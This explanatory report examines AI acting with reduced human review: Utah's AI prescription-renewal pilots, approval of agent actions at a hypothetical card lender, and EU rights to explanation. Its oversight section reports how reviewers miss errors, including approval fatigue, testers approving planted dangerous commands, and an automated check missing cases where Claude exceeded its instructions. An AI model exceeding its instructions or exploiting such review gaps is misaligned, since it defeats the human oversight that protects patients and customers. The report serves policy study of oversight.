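| Three | All later patients | After the AI issues them, for 5–10% each month | Later treatment for the sampled patients, and the system |

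Utah has since tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. Under the original terms, that phase could have covered 250 patients across 192 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before moving to phase two, and that the office must approve the move. The office also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (used for headaches) and flecainide (used for abnormal heart rhythms).

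Companies in the pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and every prescription must carry a licensed physician's name. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. But the physician's name does not show that a physician looked at the case. Under the agreement, the state will not enforce its professional-conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance in its FAQ that licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

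### What the first results measure

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

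A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. This higher figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disputed renewals got a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun.

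A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient was pregnant, a physician reading its summary would probably miss this too, and the two would agree. The May memo lists recent pregnancy and new kidney disease among the facts that may be in a full medical record but missing from pharmacy data. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment. It decided not to require this, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

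There is little evidence about how Utah's Doctronic pilot affects patients' health. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

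The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical assessment, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. This was a good answer about the pilot's safety in April but did little to address the board's objection to what would come later. The state has since set up a working group with the board to discuss the pilots.

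The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems or wrongly approves renewals. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, could inflate the agreement rate.

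The state's best reply, made in its May memo, is that a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without contacting the prescriber. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, similarly argues that the pilot deserves serious analysis, since many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions change little. The state also concedes in the memo that the comparison is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient's history, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while up-to-date records matter most in chronic illness.

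### Later pilots and the federal question

Utah has since approved more pilots. In one, with Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs. Utah went further in autumn 2026, when it allowed Nolla Health to use an AI to issue first prescriptions, initially for acne creams and gels. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes first and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, but it relies partly on photographs of the patient's face, so it would probably fail the FDA's first criterion as well as the third and fourth.

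The state describes stricter requirements for these care pilots in some respects. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and that review ends only after at least 95% agreement with no missed safety stops. A critical failure or severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review. New proposals will also go through outside evaluators. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported their introduction in October.

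Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needed FDA review. Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", which raises a separate doubt about whether software can prescribe. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's system would not qualify for the exemption once it acts alone, but the FDA seems unlikely to make it go through device review.

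Two bills in Congress take different approaches to federal regulation of AI. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy, a health law firm. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed state licensing of AI medical services.

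### Whether staged release can replace the review

A physician who reviews each renewal before it goes out can stop a bad prescription, and the record of those reviews shows how reliable the system is. Phase one of Utah's pilot provides both benefits, but the later phases provide mainly the second. Suppose the AI approves 10,000 renewals in phase three and physicians would question 9% of them, as they did at first. A sample of 5–10% would include only 45 to 90 of those 900 renewals, and the patients would already have their prescriptions. Most of these patients would probably come to no harm. Second reviewers usually saw no need for the extra information, and Doctronic's analyses, which the state received, rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

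Rare errors are a bigger problem for this approach. An error that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of not occurring in the first 250 cases, and about a 29% chance of not occurring in the first 1,250. Although full review at the start can reveal common mistakes, it cannot show that a system is safe enough to stop checking for rare and severe ones.

The system may also change after it passes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals after physicians found some escalations overcautious. The tuned version would send fewer cases to doctors, and the earlier results would not show whether it still sent the right ones. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool significantly without the scrutiny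 it received at first. Human training has a similar progression from close supervision to independence, and the state's slides include a "digital residency" among possible ways to license medical AI. But a software update can come close to replacing the system overnight, which does not happen with a newly qualified doctor, so a major update should send the system back to full review.

Staged release is therefore a reasonable substitute where errors are minor and easy to reverse, particularly if the alternative is a clinician clearing a queue. It is a poor substitute for drugs such as blood thinners, because one missed warning sign could lead to a fatal bleed. The state's May memo proposes a different arrangement for three of those drugs. Before each refill, the AI would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply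 would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.

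## Human review before an action takes effect

The most direct way to put a human decision back into the card lender's process is to hold each of the agent's actions until an underwriter approves it, much as Utah held its first prescription renewals for a physician to review. This gives the underwriter a chance to refuse, but evidence from an insurer, experiments and coding agents suggests that reviewers often approve actions they should stop.

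### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent proposes cutting the cardholder's limit from $8,000 to $6,000, and an underwriter must review the proposal before it takes effect. Five conditions must hold for the review to do more than delay the cut. The last column of the table gives the nearest provision in the EU AI Act for each condition.

| Condition | At the card lender | Nearest provision in the AI Act |
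|---|---|---|
| Time | The cut waits while the underwriter reads the file | None by name |
| Information | The screen shows the note about the customer's new job and the $100 of credit the cut would leave | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Competence | The underwriter can tell a changed payday from a lost income | Article 26(2) |
| Authority | The underwriter can refuse the cut without asking a manager | Articles 14(4)(d) and 26(2) |
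| Incentive to disagree | Refusing takes no more work than approving and does not hurt the underwriter's performance rating | None; Article 14(4)(b) covers only awareness of automation bias |

Fully meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. An underwriter with an hour for each file cannot object based on a note that the screen does not show. One who sees the note may still approve the cut if every refusal needs a written justification and the daily quota is 300 files.

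### Article 14 of the AI Act

From December 2027, Article 14 will govern human oversight of high-risk systems such as the lender's credit scoring. The current text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

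Paragraph 4 requires that the system enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions (point a), remain aware of automation bias (b), interpret its output correctly (c), disregard, override or reverse that output (d), and halt the system with a stop button or something similar (e). The lender, as deployer, is mainly responsible for the overseers' competence. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

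Neither article mentions time for review. A regulator could read it into "support", or into the requirement that oversight be effective, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The articles address incentives even less. The provider has to make it possible for an underwriter to be aware of automation bias, but an underwriter who is aware of it may still have good reasons to click "approve", such as a quota set by the lender. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the Act's uneven division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers.

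The wording of point (b) also reflects its origins in decision support. It singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which does not describe an agent that itself cuts limits.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an agent's action in advance. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. A person on the loop can override an output or press a stop button, so the lender might try to comply with a dashboard and an off-switch. But Article 14 ties oversight to risk and autonomy, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for more, since stopping the agent does not help a customer whose card it has already caused to be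 declined.

How strict the article is in practice may depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. A checklist can confirm that the lender's underwriters have an override button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they use it on the right cases.

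### Human review before agents

Legislators relied on human review long before AI agents, mostly without such experiments. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". These seven generally called for reviewers who could disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other relevant information, but none precisely defined meaningful review.

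Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of human oversight then makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame the employee who used it. Some of his evidence comes from algorithms in actual use. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing.

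Human review sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He does not want governments to drop human review and let algorithms decide, but he would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it uses the algorithm. A private lender has no equivalent public process, but it could hold itself to the same standard of evidence.

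Green's survey covers government, but review without scrutiny also happens in private companies. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours if each case had taken three minutes.

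Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software flagged claims when the patient's diagnosis was not on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or procedure. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds.

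These reviewers were qualified physicians with formal authority over the outcome, but they lacked information, time and a reason to disagree. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, and an internal document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One patient who appealed, himself a physician, waited seven months after a $350 blood test for an outside reviewer to find it medically necessary.

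Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because reviews took place after treatment. Two members later sued in California, according to The Hospitalist. The software was a matching list, far simpler than an AI agent, so this failure did not depend on recent technology. An agent would make the failure easier to repeat, because agents can produce plausible proposals for almost any kind of work.

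### Experiments on automation bias

Cigna's doctors may have known that they weren't really reviewing anything. Experiments can show whether people who are trying to review do any better. Researchers usually plant wrong suggestions among right ones and count how many of the wrong ones participants accept.

The largest effect comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. These figures do not apply directly to practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions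 and few clinics would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared AI-trained physicians who received some erroneous advice from a language model with others who received error-free advice. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups were offered AI advice, the comparison measures the effect of the errors, although the newsletter attributes the drop to using AI at all.

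Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 paid online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables and marked the suggested figure for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers varied three conditions at once: whether workers who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus.

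People who had to supply the right figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer good suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The bonus and the quality of the first suggestions made no meaningful difference. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the task's rules. An underwriter at the card lender would probably notice a proposal to cut a limit to $600 when the agent meant $6,000. A cut that misapplies the lender's policy on customers who have just changed jobs would be harder to spot, because it looks like any other cut.

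Some studies find much weaker automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks like their real work, while many of the other nine used online workers with little stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants followed wrong advice in only 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice. However, they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an underwriter with an approval queue sees the agent's proposal first.

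According to the survey, people review poorly when nothing rewards them for reviewing well. That fits the Cigna case, though the small bonus Beck and colleagues offered had no effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and perhaps dependent on the task. A minimum review time is still worth having, since nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for three minutes may not spend all that time thinking about it.

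### How people review agents

These experiments mostly test a single suggestion with a right answer. An agent's reviewer may have to check dozens of steps, and there is less research on how well people do that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised the agent on everyday tasks and could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle aquarium. Despite the human supervision, ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

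The researchers then redesigned the display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants in the last study found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but they are a reason not to judge a review screen by how much reviewers like it.

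Much larger numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, which originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic published usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March), and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

| Measure | Result | Users and tasks covered |
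|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 93% in the March document, 97% in August | Claude Code users, mostly writing software |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% | Claude Code users |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | People who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | The same group; a turn is one stretch of the agent's work |
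| Tool calls with some human involvement | 73%, an upper bound | Nearly a million calls by Anthropic's business and developer customers, almost half for software |
| Planted dangerous commands that people refused | 13.6% | 1,053 paid testers in a coding exercise |

Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 910 of the 1,053 testers approved it. This is better evidence of carelessness than a 97% approval rate alone, because most commands are harmless. Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

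Anthropic published the result to support a product change. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. The figure for careful professionals could be much higher. Even so, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that this is better than constant confirmation but points out that 11% would still have got through. The March version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic said then that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

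Experienced users auto-approve more actions but also interrupt more, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from checking each step to active monitoring. Anthropic also reported that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. However, *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code asked in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. A lender therefore can't assume that its agent will ask whenever it should.

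The information in the prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. For the card lender, an uninformative prompt would be one that reads "set limit to 6000" without showing that the customer owes $5,900.

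Coding is probably a favourable setting for this kind of supervision. Developers can test the agent's work, can often undo it, and usually bear the consequences of a bad approval themselves. An underwriter who wrongly approves a cut to a customer's credit limit may never learn that the customer's card was declined.

### Review capacity at the card lender

The rates in this calculation are all assumptions. At three minutes per case, the figure used earlier, one underwriter can review 160 cases a day, so reviewing all 20,000 of the agent's actions in a day would take 125 underwriters. If approval triggers send 2% of actions to a person, reviewing those 400 cases would take 2.5 underwriters.

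Now assume that 100 of the day's actions are harmful, that the triggers catch 80 of them, and that underwriters stop 70% of the harmful actions they see:

harmful actions stopped = 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 56

The other 44 go through. Twenty never reached a person, and an underwriter reviewed and approved the remaining 24. The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's coding test and may be quite wrong for lending.

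| Arrangement (all rates assumed) | Underwriters | Harmful actions they see | Stopped | Go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 20,000 for three minutes each; stop 70% | 125 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Review all 20,000 for 3.6 seconds each; stop 13.6% | 2.5 | 100 | About 14 | About 86 |
| Review 400; triggers catch 80; stop 70% | 2.5 | 80 | 56 | 44 |
| Review 400; triggers catch 40; stop 70% | 2.5 | 40 | 28 | 72 |
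| Review 400; triggers catch 80; stop 13.6% | 2.5 | 80 | About 11 | About 89 |

Fully staffed universal review stops the most harm, but it needs 122.5 more underwriters than reviewing only the 400 triggered cases, and it stops 14 more harmful actions a day. The first row is also generous in assuming that underwriters who review everything would catch 70% of harmful cases. Only one case in 200 would be harmful, so each underwriter would see fewer than one a day, compared with one in five, or 32 a day, with triggers. People who almost never see a bad case may well stop looking for one. If their catch rate fell below 56%, reviewing everything would stop less harm than reviewing the 400 cases.

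The realistic danger is that the lender promises to review every action but hires 2.5 people to do it, as in the second row. They would have 3.6 seconds per action, about three times as long as Cigna's doctors spent.

### Harm in a sequence of acceptable steps

These calculations count harmful actions one at a time, but an agent can also harm a customer through several actions that each deserve approval. Consider again the cardholder whose limit fell overnight, and suppose that an underwriter had reviewed every step:

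1. The agent messages the customer at about 2 a.m. to offer a payment plan. This is helpful, and the underwriter approves it.
2. The agent allows six hours for a reply. Six hours is a reasonable time to answer a message.
3. The agent records that the customer has not accepted the offer, which is true.
4. The agent cuts the limit to $6,000, which is within the lender's policy and above the balance.

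The customer lost $2,000 of credit largely because they were asleep. The deadline was too short for a message sent at that hour, a mistake that no single step contains. An underwriter who sees only the fourth step would have to look up the first to find it.

The four Friday cuts of $300 have the same structure. If the lender requires approval only for cuts above $500, all four take effect without a person's approval.

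One response is to trigger review based on the whole sequence of actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the software that coordinates an agent's steps can call in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost across the workflow. The lender could similarly keep a running total of cuts for each customer and use it to trigger review. That would catch the Friday cuts but not the overnight deadline, because nobody had thought to count it.

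Reviewing plans may help with the deadline. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, although many rejections probably reflect preferences about how to do the work. An underwriter who read "message the customer tonight, wait six hours, then cut the limit" might spot the problem at once. Someone still has to check that the agent follows the plan. Showing reviewers more at once also brings back the difficulty that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found: a full record overwhelms the reviewer, and a summary makes a flawed process look reasonable.

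The same caution applies to statistics about agents' actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but it could analyse the calls only in isolation, not in the sequences they belonged to. By that method, all four Friday cuts would count as reversible.

### When reviewing fewer actions protects more people

Reviewers' attention is scarce, so they should spend it where it is most likely to matter. The evidence supports this better than it supports dismissing human review as only for show, as some critics do, or demanding more of it, as some regulators do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving each action is already showing strain, and notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve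 every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic above supports it if the lender cannot or will not hire 125 underwriters.

Selective review can reduce interruptions. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, reports that its automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats using the check are interrupted. These figures are little evidence of safety, since a check that let every action through, including harmful ones, would cause no interruptions.

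For the lender, selective review depends above all on whether the triggers flag the harmful actions. If they flag 40 of the 100 instead of 80, the number stopped falls from 56 to 28, even if the underwriters are just as diligent. The lender can estimate what the triggers miss only by sampling actions they did not flag, which is slow. On the assumptions above, 20 of the 19,600 unflagged actions are harmful. An underwriter who checked 160 of them at random each day and never made a mistake would find a harmful one about every six days.

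Actions selected for review also have to wait for the underwriter's answer. Most limit cuts can wait until morning, but a delay in freezing a stolen card causes harm. The lender might therefore let the agent freeze the account and have a person review the freeze within the hour. The lender should describe this as review after the action takes effect.

The number of cases must also stay within what the reviewers can handle. If cautious managers add triggers until 5% of actions need approval, the same 2.5 underwriters face 1,000 cases a day and have 72 seconds for each. Each new trigger may seem to improve safety while making the review of all other cases worse.

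Finally, the lender needs to know whether its underwriters actually stop 70% of the harmful actions they see. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its stated policy allows. The paper recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, then testing reviewers with planted errors that the system prevents from taking effect. The lender could add ten bad limit cuts to each week's 2,000 cases, including some that break a rule but look normal. If the underwriters approved eight of them, a third underwriter might help, but the lender should first check what information the screen shows and what consequences underwriters face for rejecting a proposal.

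## The duty to explain a decision

A customer whose credit limit is cut can ask the underwriter who approved the cut for the reasons, but if an AI agent made the cut alone, the lender has to reconstruct the reasons from the system's data, logs and text. How hard that is depends on what the law means by an explanation.

A law may require an explanation of how a system works in general, why one outcome occurred, or what would have changed that outcome. The cardholder whose limit fell to $6,000 could read an accurate account of how the lender scores its customers without learning why their own limit fell. They could also learn that a late car payment was the main cause without learning whether paying on time would have prevented the cut. US credit law mostly requires the second kind of explanation, since lenders must state their principal reasons, while EU law draws on all three.

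### A refusal over ten euros a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty clearly covers the solely automated decisions in Article 22, such as the agent's cuts. Replacing the underwriter with the agent therefore gives the customer a clear right to an explanation, but also makes the explanation harder to give.

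The leading interpretation of that phrase comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was insufficient, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

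The Vienna court that heard her case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so CK could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must cover both the mechanism and its result. It must also be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person comment on the decision and contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested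 that a national court might accept a counterfactual, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The card lender therefore cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its agent is complicated. Nor can it just send the customer the agent's log, because a detailed description of steps is not an adequate explanation. The explanation must also match the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how its actual profiling had reached its result, whatever it had told CK earlier. That case involved an ordinary credit score, so mismatches between explanations and decisions predate AI agents.

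The lender might object that the agent's workings are a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this objection must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then balances the interests in that case. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had done. A lender that rents its agent from a vendor may never have had the information to hand over.

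### A decision "on the basis of the output"

The EU AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, gives it to people affected by a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

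That wording fits decision support. When an agent cuts a credit limit, the lender could argue that it took no decision on the basis of an output, because the agent's output was itself the decision. A court would probably reject this argument. As an organisation, the lender can act through software, and it would be perverse to require explanations for decisions that AI influenced but not for those it made.

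Even if the argument succeeded, the customer could usually rely on the GDPR, which covers the solely automated decisions that an agent makes. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Roughly, then, Article 86 applies when an underwriter cuts a customer's limit after reading a score, and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies when the agent cuts it.

| Question | An answer at the card lender | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
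|---|---|---|---|
| How does the system work? | Late payments and high balances lower the score, and a low score can lead to a cut | Required, in plain terms | Only the system's role in the procedure |
| Why this outcome? | A late car payment and a higher balance lowered this customer's score | Required | The main elements of the decision |
| What would have changed it? | With an on-time payment, the limit would have stayed at $8,000 | May be sufficient for profiling | Not mentioned |

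An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it and partly because it covers only high-risk systems. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 itself requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful", although a court could read that purpose into those words, as happened with the GDPR.

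The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain in practice. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave it as 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring to December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so customers may struggle to use it before then.

### Explaining a score

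Lenders can explain a credit score by feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs, or features, that produced it. The calculation needs a point of comparison, because a late payment lowers a score only relative to some other score. For the cardholder, the natural comparison is the previous score of 702, which has since fallen by 61 points to 641. Suppose that two things changed in between. The customer paid the car loan late, and the card balance rose from 58% to 74% of the limit. A very simple scoring model might work like this:

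score = 760 − 45 × (number of late payments) − (balance as a percentage of the limit)

before: 760 − 0 − 58 = 702

after: 760 − 45 − 74 = 641

The late payment accounts for 45 of the lost points and the higher balance for 16. These are easy to separate because the model is additive, so each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

In many models the features interact. Suppose that in a second model the late payment alone would cost 35 points and the higher balance alone would cost 6, but together they cost 61. The combination accounts for the extra 20 points, and the division now depends on which change the lender counts first. Starting with the late payment gives it 35 points and leaves 26 for the balance. Starting with the balance gives it 6 points and leaves 55 for the late payment. A common solution, the Shapley value, takes the average over every possible order:

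late payment: (35 + 55) ÷ 2 = 45

higher balance: (26 + 6) ÷ 2 = 16

Both models therefore produce the same explanation. Now suppose the lender cuts limits when the score falls below 690.

| What changed | Score in the additive model | Score in the interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 702 | 702 |
| Only the balance rose | 686: cut | 696: no cut |
| Only the car payment was late | 657: cut | 667: cut |
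| Both | 641: cut | 641: cut |

If the customer had paid the car loan on time, the additive model would still have changed the limit, but the interacting model would not have. A letter attributing 45 points to the late payment would be accurate in both cases, but the customer could not learn from it whether paying on time would have helped. To find out, the lender has to rerun the model with the payment recorded as on time, which is quick and gives an exact answer.

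Attribution has other weaknesses. The Financial Stability Board warns in its June 2026 draft that explanations can depend on assumptions and on correlations between features, and it advises firms not to rely too much on any single method. This customer's late payment and higher balance might both result from the later payday at the new job. The calculation would then treat one cause as two.

### What changes when an agent acts

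A lender can attribute a score to its inputs because the scoring model turns a fixed list of them into one number. The agent had no fixed list when it started work at 2:10 a.m. It chose which records to retrieve, and it found the note about the new job only because it looked there. The customer's failure to reply to the overnight offer also became an input to the cut, although the agent had helped to cause it by choosing when to send the message. An attribution that ranked "no reply" as the main cause would be correct, but it would omit the agent's role in causing it, which is the most important part of the explanation.

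The outcome may also depend on other systems. If the agent had asked a payroll service to confirm the new job, the request could have timed out. If the customer used their own budgeting agent, it could have answered the offer with "not now". Either event could have decided whether the limit fell, although neither is a fact about the customer's finances.

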